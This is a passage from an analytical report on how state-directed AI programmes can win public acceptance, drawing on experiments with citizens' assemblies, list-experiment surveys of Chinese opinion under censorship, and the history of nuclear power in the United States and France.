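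When the assembly had agreed with the decision, the losers' acceptance was 0.58 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 than without an assembly. When either politicians or voters had overruled the assembly, acceptance was about the same as without one. Holding a referendum raised acceptance by 1.17 points, twice as much as an assembly that agreed with the decision. Both mainly affected people who distrusted politicians, usually the hardest group for a government to win over.

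*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) reports a Belgian experiment in which ignoring an assembly's advice made a decision less acceptable than holding no assembly. In the experiment, 3,102 people in Flanders read about a decision on how to spend €10 million on transport. Compared with deciding without an assembly, following an assembly's advice raised acceptance by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, and ignoring it lowered acceptance by 0.53 points. Ignoring the advice also reduced general trust in the Flemish government, but following it did not measurably increase that trust.

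The studies used different scales, so the table gives each effect as a percentage of the full scale.

| What changed | Change in acceptance | Study |
|---|---|---|
| People got the outcome they wanted (Sweden) | +42% | Esaiasson and colleagues |
| Voters decided instead of local politicians (Sweden) | +2%, possibly chance | Esaiasson and colleagues |
| Voters decided instead of parliament (Ireland, losers only) | +12% | Germann and colleagues |
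| An assembly agreed with the decision (Ireland, losers only) | +6% | Germann and colleagues |
| An assembly disagreed and was overruled (Ireland, losers only) | +1%, possibly chance | Germann and colleagues |
| The government followed an assembly's advice (Flanders) | +8% | Van Dijk and Lefevere |
| The government ignored an assembly's advice (Flanders) | −9% | Van Dijk and Lefevere |

The Irish referendum may have had a larger effect than the Swedish one because the Irish experiment included only people on the losing side and concerned a much bigger decision. In a German experiment, Towfigh and colleagues (2016) found that direct votes raised acceptance on important issues, particularly among people who disagreed with the result. It is less clear why overruling an assembly did harm in Flanders but not in Ireland. Perhaps the Irish losers took some comfort from the assembly's support, while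 many people in Flanders had no such stake in its advice.

The Flemish result is worrying because governments often don't carry out everything an assembly recommends. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite a count of 55 assemblies by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which about four in ten saw all their recommendations carried out and five in ten only some. In their own experiment, following half of the advice also left people less satisfied than having no assembly. France's climate convention did worse than most. According to Germann and colleagues, the government rejected 53% of its recommendations and weakened or otherwise changed another 37%.

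Making the advice binding would prevent this, but experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland by Bächtiger and co-authors found that citizens were very reluctant to give assemblies binding power. Most wanted assemblies as additions to existing institutions. A government could instead promise to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date, and ask the assembly only questions on which it is prepared to follow the advice. It would also need to choose members carefully, since Germann warns, based on a later experiment, that even minor biases in an assembly's membership matter.

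### Procedure in AI regulation

The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg partly tests whether the same pattern holds for AI. The aim of a proposed regulation mattered about four times as much to people as whether governments or firms would write it. This fits the Swedish finding that people care more about what an authority decides than how it decides. But none of the proposals mentioned a hearing, published reasons or a right of appeal, so the experiment did not test procedural fairness in Tyler's sense.

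Respondents also rated each proposal separately, and even the less popular features scored above the midpoint of the scale, so many people would evidently tolerate rules that were not their first choice. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules which match public preferences are more likely to win trust and compliance, but they measured only the preferences. One of their results supports giving ordinary people a voice: respondents with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did. Officials who consulted only such people would underestimate the public's wish for caution.

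Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that an AI system can work well and still provoke resistance if people do not recognise anyone's right to set its rules. Social media companies, for instance, gave people far more opportunity to speak but faced growing anger about who decided what others would see. The paper makes a legal argument about perceived legitimacy and presents no new data.

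The article proposes three principles. Integration means that institutions people already recognise as rule-makers, such as legislatures and agencies, should set the important rules for AI. Representative Trahan's complaint that Congress had not authorised the administration's strategy is an objection on these grounds. Familiarity means publishing the rules and the reasons for them in plain language, and keeping them stable enough for people to learn. Contestation means that anyone affected by a decision can get a prompt, impartial review by people who see the full record and whose findings lead to real remedies.

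Abiri relies on Tyler to argue that explanations and hearings make people more willing to accept decisions they dislike. The Swedish experiments cast doubt on this for national policy, so integration and familiarity may increase acceptance less than the article suggests. The case for contestation is stronger, because appeals usually concern a decision about a particular person or company. Abiri also warns that if appeals never change anything, people come to see the procedure as a performance. Much the same happened when the Flemish government ignored its assembly.

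### Why secrecy makes fairness hard to see

A government that runs a frontier AI programme has good reasons for secrecy. Foreign spies could copy a model if they obtained its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. A detailed report of how testers got a model to help design a weapon could teach others to do the same. But residents cannot comment usefully on a project that officials refuse to describe, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials applied their rules evenly. The US Atomic Energy Commission faced a similar conflict over the hazards of nuclear reactors.

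Governments can safely publish much of what people need to judge a procedure. A government could keep model weights, test questions and security weaknesses secret while disclosing who makes each decision, what standards a model must meet, how to appeal and how many models it has blocked. Abiri similarly recommends stable published principles, and short letters giving reasons in serious cases, for AI systems too complicated to explain decision by decision. By this standard, the Trump administration went too far when it kept its whole framework for reviewing models confidential, because officials could have removed the sensitive tests and published the rest.

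Some evidence will have to stay secret, so the public must rely on other people to examine it. The Irish and Flemish experiments give some reason to think this can work, since respondents reacted to how the government treated an assembly even though they had no part in it. However, they knew what the assembly had advised and whether the government had followed that advice. Anyone who examines secret evidence for the public should therefore be free to publish a conclusion and say whether the government accepted it.

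### People who can see the secrets

Legislators with security clearances are the most democratic choice of overseers for a secret programme, because voters elected them. In the United States, members of the congressional intelligence committees can learn about secret programmes but cannot freely tell voters about them. Committee members and a special court knew that the National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk before Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013. Their knowledge did little to quiet the controversy, and Congress voted two years later to end the bulk collection. This is only one case, and people might have reacted differently if they had known about the programme and its overseers from the start. For an AI programme, approval by legislators from the opposition party would probably reassure more people than approval by the president's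 allies, because trust in the government on AI closely follows party.

Inspectors general are officials who investigate an agency from within and report to its head and to Congress. They have professional staff and can examine secret files, so they are better placed than busy legislators to find out whether an AI agency favoured one company or hid a failed test. However, they depend on the president, who can dismiss many of them, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. They also give the public little voice, since they mostly examine what an agency has already done.

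Outside evaluators suit AI particularly well because they can test a model themselves and publish a verdict without revealing the tests. They would also meet the public's demand for safety reviews. Their credibility depends on who pays them and what they are allowed to see. Abiri cites research on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. The research found that the board's reliance on Meta limited its independence and its access to data. The auditors promised under the White House Accord could have the same problem, since the companies will hire them. If the state built the models, an evaluator that answered to the ministry building them would also lack independence, and Congress might have to appoint and pay the evaluator instead.

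Delayed disclosure gives the public the evidence once it has become less dangerous. American rules require the government to declassify historically valuable records after 25 years, with exceptions. A few years might be enough for many records about AI, because the most capable model of one year soon becomes ordinary. Instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous for much longer. Delayed disclosure also gives officials an incentive to decide for reasons they can defend, because they know others will eventually read those reasons. But a town that lost a dispute over a data centre would see the evidence only long after builders had finished the centre. Abiri notes that disclosure may also reduce trust if it exposes failures and offers no way to correct them.

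Such checks could work without the public giving the government credit for them. The Swedish, Irish and Flemish experiments all described decisions that people could read about, so they provide little evidence on how the public responds to checks on secret evidence. Researchers could test this by describing the same secret AI programme to all participants and varying only who had examined it: the ministry itself, legislators from both parties, or an outside evaluator that had published its verdict. The answers of people who disliked the programme would matter most. The Flemish experiment suggests that if a government appoints an outside evaluator and then openly overrides its verdict, the public may be less willing to accept the programme than if the government had never asked for one.

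## Acceptance under censorship: the case of China

China is the largest case of state-directed AI, and its public appears to approve of AI far more than Americans do. The government also controls much of what people can read about AI, and it punishes some of its critics. Researchers therefore can't assume, as they usually can in Ireland or Belgium, that people who say they accept a decision mean it. They also have to ask whether people would still accept the decision if they knew what the censors had removed.

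### What Chinese people tell pollsters

The most widely quoted figures come from a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) writes that 69% of Chinese respondents said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 10% in China thought the risks outweighed the benefits, and 92% accepted or approved of the use of AI.

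Other pollsters find high approval in China. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) puts trust in AI at 72% in China and 32% in the United States. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025, and 87% of its Chinese respondents trusted AI, according to Telum Media's *AI trust higher among Chinese public than in the West*. Edelman's two figures for China differ by 15 points in the same year, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

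The most recent comparison is a Gallup poll of 37 countries from September 2026. *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* (Cave) reports that more than 90% of Chinese respondents said AI would mostly make daily life better, while only 36% of Americans saw it as mostly helpful. More than two-thirds of Nigerians and Israelis also said AI would improve daily life, and they can criticise their governments far more freely than Chinese people can. Positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries, and the most worried countries were rich and Western. The Chinese public would therefore probably be fairly optimistic about AI even without censorship.

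Many Chinese workers also have less to fear from today's AI than Americans do, because chatbots are a less immediate threat to physical jobs than to office jobs. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* estimates that about 72% of China's workforce does jobs that require physical presence, such as factory work and deliveries, compared with 47% in the United States.

Nearly all these questions are about AI as a technology, not about the state directing it. Someone can enjoy a free chatbot and have no opinion of the State Council's plans. The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg came closer to measuring support for state direction, but its Chinese respondents' preference for government rules may partly reflect caution about criticizing the government.

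### Results, and whether they are fair

The usual explanation for Chinese confidence in the state is performance legitimacy, the idea that people accept the Communist Party's direction of the economy because it has presided over four decades of rapid growth. *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*, a Slovenian summary of a CNN report from September 2026, cites an Edelman survey in which 86% of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do the right thing, compared with 39% of Americans. It also quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, who thinks people in China strongly expect the government to step in if AI goes badly wrong. People who expect that can use AI products without worrying much about the risks.

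Growth alone may not be enough to keep this confidence. In *Economic Legitimation in a New Era*, Eaton and Hasmath (2020) argue that citizens also judge whether the state intervenes fairly in the economy. They surveyed 1,025 adults in six Chinese cities by telephone in late 2015 and early 2016, asking what the state should do and how well it did it.

| Task | Agreed that it is the state's job | Agreed that the state does it well |
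|---|---|---|
| Stimulating the economy in a crisis | Nearly 80% | 71% |
| Protecting the environment, even at a cost to growth | 86% | 60% for the central government, 46% for provinces |
| Ensuring fair competition between companies | 77% | 40%, for competition between state-owned and private firms |

Eighty-seven percent of respondents thought it important for the state to develop large companies that can compete globally, which is what the 2017 AI plan set out to do. Many also objected to favouritism. More people said that the state was failing to ensure fair competition between state-owned and private firms (43%) than said it was succeeding, and 69% called corruption a major problem in state-owned companies. Support for state ownership was 68% for defence but under half for telecommunications, the industry on the list most like AI.

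If these attitudes carry over to AI, Chinese citizens would accept state support for AI companies but resent it if the companies were chosen for their connections. Respondents then in their twenties, now in their thirties, were the most critical. But the survey is a decade old and left out rural areas, so it is only a rough guide to opinion about AI today.

More than four in ten people told a stranger on the telephone that the state was doing a poor job of policing competition, so fear doesn't silence all criticism. How honestly people answer evidently depends on the subject.

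AI is most likely to damage the government's record through its effect on jobs. ChinaTalk reports that in a 2025 survey by the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, 71.59% of young people worried about finding good work and about AI's effect on it. In another survey, by the research institute of the technology company Tencent, nearly 80% feared that AI would devalue their skills. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, is roughly three times the overall urban rate of about 5%, according to PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced*.

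People in China are very worried about their jobs but also very positive about AI. Qian, in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, suggests that much of the apparent enthusiasm is something people learned from an earlier upheaval. China exposed its state enterprises to the market in the 1990s, and by the end of 1999 more than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs. Qian thinks Chinese people concluded that the only permissible response to such a change was to adapt. An employee who thinks this way will learn to use AI at work and may call it beneficial, but out of resignation. Qian's argument rests on history, not on a measurement of people's motives, but it fits the KPMG survey, in which 93% of Chinese employees used AI at work and more than 40% said it had increased their workload, stress and pressure.

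### Control in place of consent

Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues that the AI debate in China is quiet because the state controls it, not because the public consents. Censors have removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools or warned that AI could lower the quality of creative work. Individual critics also face retaliation. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national cyber identification system would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. The authorities deleted Lao's posts and suspended the account, and state media joined in attacking Lao.

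Wang considers the loss of independent organisations just as important. In the United States, people who dislike a data centre can join a residents' group, find a lawyer, talk to a reporter and vote out the county board. Since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, the Chinese government has crushed independent organisations, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. The same private annoyance would therefore lead to far fewer visible protests in China.

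The government does allow people to complain online about scams and job losses, particularly if they present them as matters of responsible governance. A Chinese court recently ruled that a company could not dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken over the job, and the case was a popular topic. Complaints that the government is willing to deal with are therefore easy to find, while complaints about its own use of AI are rare. Anyone who judged Chinese opinion by online posts would conclude that people worry about employers and fraudsters but hardly at all about surveillance.

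Wang makes a strong case that the lack of open opposition is not evidence of consent, but a weaker case that consent is missing, because a government can silence its critics whether they are many or few. Someone may also be sincerely pleased with AI but unable to say so if they later became unhappy with it. To find out how many people hide their views, researchers need to ask in a way that makes it safe to answer honestly.

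### Counting hidden opinions

A list experiment can estimate how common Kuran's preference falsification is without exposing anybody.

Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. The control group sees three harmless statements, such as "I like spicy food", "I enjoy long train journeys" and "I prefer tea to coffee", and respondents say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The treatment group sees the same three statements and a sensitive one, such as "I support the government's AI programme". These respondents also give only a number, so an answer of "two" doesn't reveal whether someone supports the programme.

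Suppose that the control group agrees with 2.0 of its three statements on average, and the treatment group with 2.6 of its four. Because chance decided who went into which group, the treatment group should also agree with about 2.0 of the harmless statements. The sensitive statement must account for the rest:

share who agree with the sensitive statement = 2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6, or about 60%

If 90% of people say they support the programme when asked directly, about 30% of people appear to be claiming support they do not feel.

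The method gives a much less precise estimate than a direct question. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.8 in their answers, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 if all 2,000 answered directly. The method also fails to protect people who agree with all four statements, because an answer of four shows that they agree with the sensitive one. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them.

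Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) used list experiments to measure support for the Communist Party in two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020. When asked directly in June, 94% said they supported Xi's leadership. Estimated support in the list experiments was between 65% and 70%. Asked directly, 86% agreed that China's system of government was the best for the country, compared with just over half in the list experiments.

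The difference was even more striking on protest. When asked directly in June, 64% said they would not join a protest against the government. Only 8% of them, or about 5% of all respondents, gave fear as the reason. In the list experiments, nearly 40% indicated that fear of repression kept them from protesting.

Direct questions can even mislead researchers about which groups are loyal. When Carter and colleagues asked directly, members of ethnic minorities seemed more supportive of Xi than the Han majority, but in the list experiments the Han were more supportive by about 20 points. This is most likely because minorities face harsher repression and so have more reason to hide what they think.

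Earlier studies disagree about how common falsification is. Two online list experiments, published in 2018 and 2019, found that people overstated trust in national leaders by 28 percentage points and confidence in the central government by 25, about as much as Carter and colleagues found for Xi. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022), which cites both, found smaller gaps on trust. Its survey of 1,602 internet users ran between April and June 2018, soon after China removed presidential term limits. The paper also discusses a list experiment that Wenfang Tang conducted in face-to-face interviews in 2012 and 2013, which found the smallest gap of all.

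| Study | Opinion | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Trust in the central government | 92% | 88% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trust in the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trust in local government | 72.3% | 67% |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Support for removing the presidential term limit | 59.6% | About 37% |
| Carter and colleagues, June 2020 | Support for Xi's leadership | 94% | 65–70% |
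| Carter and colleagues, June 2020 | The government works for the people | 91% | About 65% |
| Carter and colleagues, June 2020 | China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% |

Tang's result may be too favourable to the government. Interviewers report that some people count the statements on their fingers, which can reveal the answers the list is meant to hide. The difference between the 2018 and 2020 figures is harder to explain, because the questions and samples also differed.

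Nicholson and Huang conclude that most Chinese people trust the central government, though fewer than say they do. The result on the term limit indirectly supports this conclusion. If people were too frightened to answer honestly even in a list experiment, they would presumably have endorsed the president's longer rule too, but the researchers found no majority for it. The estimate was too imprecise to show that a majority opposed it either.

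Fear is probably not the only reason people exaggerate their trust in government. Nicholson and Huang also measured how much people adjust their behaviour to make a good impression. Those who did so most were the most likely to overstate their trust in the central government, though not in local government. Some people may praise the central government in surveys simply to be polite.

Carter and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit on support, because some people may fear online surveillance even when they give only a number. But careless answers can lower the estimates. Random answers average 1.5 on a list of three and 2.0 on a list of four, which looks like 50% support. If a fifth of respondents answered randomly and 90% of the others were sincere supporters, the list experiment would show 82% support. The researchers' results changed little when they excluded inattentive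 respondents, so carelessness is unlikely to account for a gap of 25 points or more, but true support could be somewhat higher than the list experiments suggest.

### What people think when they know more

List experiments can reveal opinions that people hide, but they can't show what those people would think if they were better informed. To study that question, researchers have told Chinese respondents about uses of technology that the state prefers not to advertise.

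Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) surveyed 750 college students in three regions of China about the social credit system, a collection of government schemes that record the behavior of people and companies and reward or punish them for it. Students who read about the system's potential for repression supported it significantly less. Reading that it helped to keep order did not raise support, probably because students had often heard that argument.

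Guo and Kostka (2025) ran a larger online experiment in the summer of 2023, with 4,507 respondents in mainland China. Everyone read a story about the ordinary daily life of Xiao Zhang, an invented character. In eight of the nine versions, the state watched people, censored them, or both, and it did this either to everybody or to Xiao Zhang in particular. Respondents then rated how they would feel in Xiao Zhang's position and what they thought of the government's methods.

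All eight versions reduced positive feelings such as happiness and security. Negative feelings such as anger rose measurably in only three, all of which had the state watching Xiao Zhang personally. Attitudes to the government's methods also worsened. Guo and Kostka estimate that the loss of positive feelings accounted for 40% to 80% of this change, and the increase in negative feelings for only 3% to 10%. These shares are less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers varied the story and not the feelings. Some people may have come to disapprove of the methods first and felt less secure as a result.

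If Guo and Kostka are right, knowledge of repression makes people less comfortable with the state's technology without making most of them angry. Vaguely uneasy people are much less likely to protest than furious people, so a government might lose a good deal of sincere support without seeing any change in how people behave.

The story had much less effect on what people said about the government's real digital policies, and most of those effects could have been due to chance. Respondents may have been more careful when the question was about their own government. They may also have persuaded themselves that surveillance is aimed at other people. In a separate interview, one person said that only criminals would mind it. Or respondents may have learned little about their own lives from a story about an invented character. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, so it is better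 evidence that knowledge could reduce support than that it would do so outside a survey.

People's reactions also depend on how close the technology comes to their private lives. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) ran two online experiments in spring 2023, each with more than 1,000 respondents. Everyone read about the benefits of digital surveillance, and some also read that the state used it to monitor the whole population, to repress dissidents, or both. This information reduced support for all four kinds of surveillance studied, especially the more intrusive ones. People largely accepted cameras in public places and housing estates, but support fell sharply when the state monitored their smartphones. Because everyone read about the benefits, the drop cannot simply reflect a one-sided text.

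Chinese citizens might accept AI that controls traffic but object to the state reading their conversations with a chatbot. So far they have little reason to think about such surveillance, because censors delete the posts most likely to raise it.

Access to information may not be enough to change this. In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free tools to bypass censorship. Access alone had little effect, because most students did not use it to read about politics. When the researchers also encouraged students to read foreign news, many kept reading it and became more critical of the government. Censorship evidently works partly by keeping people unaware of information they would want.

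### How much of the approval is sincere

Much of the Chinese approval of AI is probably sincere. Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on AI, but those on other topics allow a rough test of the KPMG result. If Chinese respondents overstated their approval of AI by 14 points, about as much as they did their trust in the central government in 2018, the true figure would be 55% instead of 69%. If they overstated it by 28 points, near the top of the range for support for Xi, it would be about 41%. Even that is above the American figure of 35%. Opinions about a consumer technology are also much less dangerous to express than opinions about Xi, so the exaggeration is probably smaller.

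Reported approval of the state's role in AI is more doubtful, because questions about it are closer to questions about the Party. The list experiments still suggest that at least half of the public supports the government in some form. A Chinese AI programme can therefore draw on considerable real goodwill, though much less than the usual figures of 90% or more imply.

It is harder to say how much approval depends on missing information. In the KPMG survey, 69% of Chinese respondents thought that existing safeguards for AI were sufficient, but only 49% were aware of any AI rules or policies in their country. At least 20% (69% minus 49%) therefore thought the safeguards were sufficient without knowing of any rules or policies. People can also be unaware of policies for reasons other than censorship, as most Swiss people were of their own carbon rebate. But in the experiments on surveillance,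 people consistently became less supportive once they knew more about repression. Approval of AI that the state uses to watch and control people is the most likely to depend on ignorance, while approval of translation apps and delivery robots should hardly depend on it.

No survey method can reveal what Chinese people would think after years of open debate. When people hide an opinion they already hold, which is called preference falsification, a good enough question might bring it out, but censorship can stop people from forming an opinion at all. An experiment that gives them a paragraph of new information is a poor substitute for newspapers, opposition parties and court cases, which would also let the government's supporters respond.

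The surveys also do not show how stable the acceptance is. Official use of the results may discourage dissent. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, took the 69% figure as proof of optimism and suggested that practical benefits and stronger legal safeguards might explain it. Readers with doubts about AI may conclude that hardly anyone shares them and withhold those doubts in later surveys.

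Kuran showed how such silence can end suddenly. Suppose that ten workers dislike a policy. The first will complain even if nobody else does, the second will complain once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. Once the first worker complains, the other nine follow. But if the first worker becomes slightly more cautious and waits for somebody else to begin, nobody complains, even though they all dislike the policy as much as before. Neither an outside observer nor the government could tell from the silence how close the workers were to speaking up.

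People in China complied with strict COVID-19 controls for most of three years, under heavy digital surveillance. Then, in November 2022, crowds in several major cities protested against the restrictions, many holding up blank sheets of paper, and within weeks the government abandoned most of its controls. AI has not burdened the Chinese public nearly as much as the lockdowns did, so there is no particular reason to expect a similar revolt against it. But the public had also seemed to accept the lockdowns until shortly before the protests began.

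## How earlier state-led technology programmes kept or lost acceptance

China's lockdowns ended within three years, and no AI programme has run for much longer. Nuclear power has a far longer record. From the 1940s onwards, governments in the United States, France and Japan promoted a technology that could cause a disaster and that most citizens could not judge for themselves. These governments combined trust, rivalry, payments and secrecy, and their citizens were free to protest and vote. Two public data systems, in Singapore and England, have shorter histories but help show how people react when a government may use their information for something they did not agree to.

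### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to manage the development, use and control of military and civilian atomic energy, according to the NRC's *Atomic Energy Commission*. The commission took over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories. For its first eight years it was close to a single state project, since the government owned the reactors and nuclear material, and companies worked only as its contractors. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors and made the commission responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety.

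On 1 March 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about two and a half times as powerful as its scientists had predicted. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's 23 crew members died that September. The commission insisted that fallout posed little danger to Americans. Scientists outside the commission disagreed, and some collected children's milk teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance that builds up in bone. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground.

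The dispute over fallout from nuclear tests hurt the US Atomic Energy Commission because the same agency set off the bombs and told the public whether the tests were safe. Even accurate reassurances sounded like advocacy. Outsiders with the right equipment could eventually check the commission's claims by measuring fallout in teeth and milk. They would have no such evidence about an AI model that a government kept inside its own laboratory.

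Critics in the 1960s also charged that the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) rules for civilian reactors were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1972 and 1973 the AEC held long public hearings on whether emergency cooling would work in an accident, and some of its own researchers voiced doubts. By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. President Gerald Ford signed the law abolishing the AEC on 11 October 1974. Its work passed the next January to the NRC and to a research agency that became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, according to the official history by Wellock and Boyle (2025).

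That department now runs the Genesis Mission but does not license AI companies, so the old conflict has not returned. It would return if the government built frontier models itself and the same officials certified them as safe.

Most Americans still favoured nuclear power when Congress abolished the commission. The people who had lost confidence in the commission were mainly scientists, environmental groups and legislators. Evidently, an agency can lose its standing with the people who watch it closely long before polls show a problem.

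### American opinion and Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reviews more than forty polls taken in the following months. The most useful series is from the Harris poll, which had regularly asked Americans whether they favoured building more nuclear plants.

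| Time of poll | Lead of supporters over opponents |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 points |
| Shortly after the accident | 1 point |
| August 1979 | 19 points |
| October and November 1979 | Opponents ahead in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 points |

Support for nuclear power fell a second time after the official inquiry reported in late October. For a few weeks, the inquiry may have reduced support almost as much as the accident had. A government that investigates its own failures openly should expect a similar fall, though hiding them carries risks too. Majorities consistently accused the company that ran the plant of concealing the danger, and *Nuclear reactions* reports that trust in the nuclear industry fell to its lowest level ever.

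The accident hardly changed people's beliefs about safety. Just after it, 30% thought nuclear plants "not so safe", only two points more than the previous October. Opposition to having a plant nearby did not grow either, because it had already risen sharply by October 1978. Harris found that month that 56% would oppose a plant in their community and 35% would favour one, a reversal of earlier results. In a 1979 poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 23% wanted every nuclear plant closed and 60% did not.

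As with AI today, answers depended heavily on the options pollsters offered. Between 67% and 75% of respondents approved of a pause in building until safety questions were answered, but only 21% to 26% objected to new licences if the government insisted on better safety standards.

Nuclear power lost more support in the years after the accident than immediately after it. The sociologist Eugene Rosa analysed 26 years of polls and found that opinion was about evenly divided after the accident and that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s (IEEE Spectrum, *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support*). The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 hardened that opposition. In 1999, 45% of Americans supported nuclear power, down ten points from 1989, even though 60% thought the plants had become safer (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*).

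Forty years after the accident, Gallup still found Americans evenly split on nuclear power, at 49% each. Support has since risen. Bisconti Research (2026), which works for the nuclear sector, reports 77% in favour and 23% opposed, though only 30% were strongly in favour. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 59% favoured building more plants.

Public opinion only partly explains why America stopped building reactors. Utilities were cancelling orders before 1979 because costs had risen and electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected.

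### France, where parties agreed

In March 1974, months after oil prices soared, the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced that the country would order 13 large reactors within two years. More followed, and by 1990 nuclear plants generated about three-quarters of France's electricity. The state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered, owned and ran them. Global Chance, a group critical of nuclear power, points out that parliament never voted on any of the major decisions between the 1960s and the 1980s. A small elite of state engineers made those decisions in private.

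National pride helped French engineers win acceptance for nuclear power. In *The Radiance of France* (1998), the historian Gabrielle Hecht described how they presented reactors after the Second World War as a way to restore France's standing after defeat and occupation. That pride survived even after France gave up its own reactor design in 1969 and began building an American one under licence. By 1974 the government could appeal to independence from foreign oil instead. That argument still persuades people. In Toluna Harris Interactive's *Les Français et le nucléaire* (2025), a poll partly paid for by the industry, 85% of respondents agreed that nuclear power contributes to French energy independence, and 62% that it helps against climate change.

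*Nuclear Politics in France* reports that French opinion had been consistently more anti-nuclear than pro-nuclear. The nuclear programme still went ahead because the governing parties agreed on it, so elections seldom gave voters a choice. *Policy beyond politics* (Brouard and Guinaudeau, 2014) argues that public opinion affects nuclear policy only when parties have something to gain by making it an issue. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparison of several countries by Thurner, Brouard and colleagues, likewise concludes that neither a critical public nor large protests are enough to change the policy. The French programme was therefore accepted without much public support, and agreement among leaders kept it going, as it did for Apollo.

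The defeat of the Plogoff plant fits this account. EDF and the state usually offered host communes a good deal, since the local business tax from a nuclear plant could transform a village's budget. Plogoff, on the western tip of Brittany, opposed the plant anyway. When the official inquiry opened early in 1980, the mayor had the files burned, and residents fought riot police for about six weeks. The 1981 presidential election ended the project, because the winner, the Socialist François Mitterrand, had promised to cancel it and did. In 1977, a police grenade had killed a demonstrator at the site of another reactor, at Creys-Malville. No major party took up the opposition to that reactor in time, and EDF and its partners finished it. Mitterrand's government went on building plants elsewhere.

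### Similar fears, different trust

*Nuclear power and the public* (Slovic, Flynn and colleagues, 2000) compared survey answers from France and the United States and found that the French saw about as much risk in nuclear power as Americans did. But the French had more trust in the experts, officials and companies in charge, saw more need for nuclear power, and were more willing to leave decisions about it to the authorities.

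This is hard to reconcile with Siegrist's model, in which trust works partly by making a technology seem less risky. An earlier comparison of France and the United States found that more trusting people saw less risk within each country, but that the French were both more trusting and more worried than Americans. Trust probably affects how much risk people will tolerate as well as how much they perceive. Someone who believes that competent engineers are watching a machine may accept it and still think it dangerous.

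Acceptance also depends on the benefits people see. Wiegman, Gutteling and Cadet (1995) compared the French with the Dutch, about 90% of whom opposed new nuclear plants. The French saw more risk in nuclear power than the Dutch did, but also more benefit.

After the Three Mile Island accident, 76% of the French called it serious or catastrophic, and only 13% thought their own country was immune, according to Resources for the Future's *The accident heard around the world*. Yet French opposition to nuclear power, which had been declining since 1977, seems to have kept declining, while opposition in Canada and Sweden rose sharply.

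Some of this trust may have followed the reactors rather than preceded them, because by the time of the comparison with America, France had run dozens of them for years without a disaster. The preference for experts has lasted. In a survey of 2,135 adults for the French nuclear regulator, 36% wanted a committee of scientific experts to monitor the effects of a hazardous installation on its surroundings, 30% wanted public inspectors, and 4% wanted a committee of local citizens (Lutun, 2025, *Baromètre 2025 La perception des risques par les Français*). A French government that wanted to run an AI laboratory could draw on a deference to experts that an American government could not count on.

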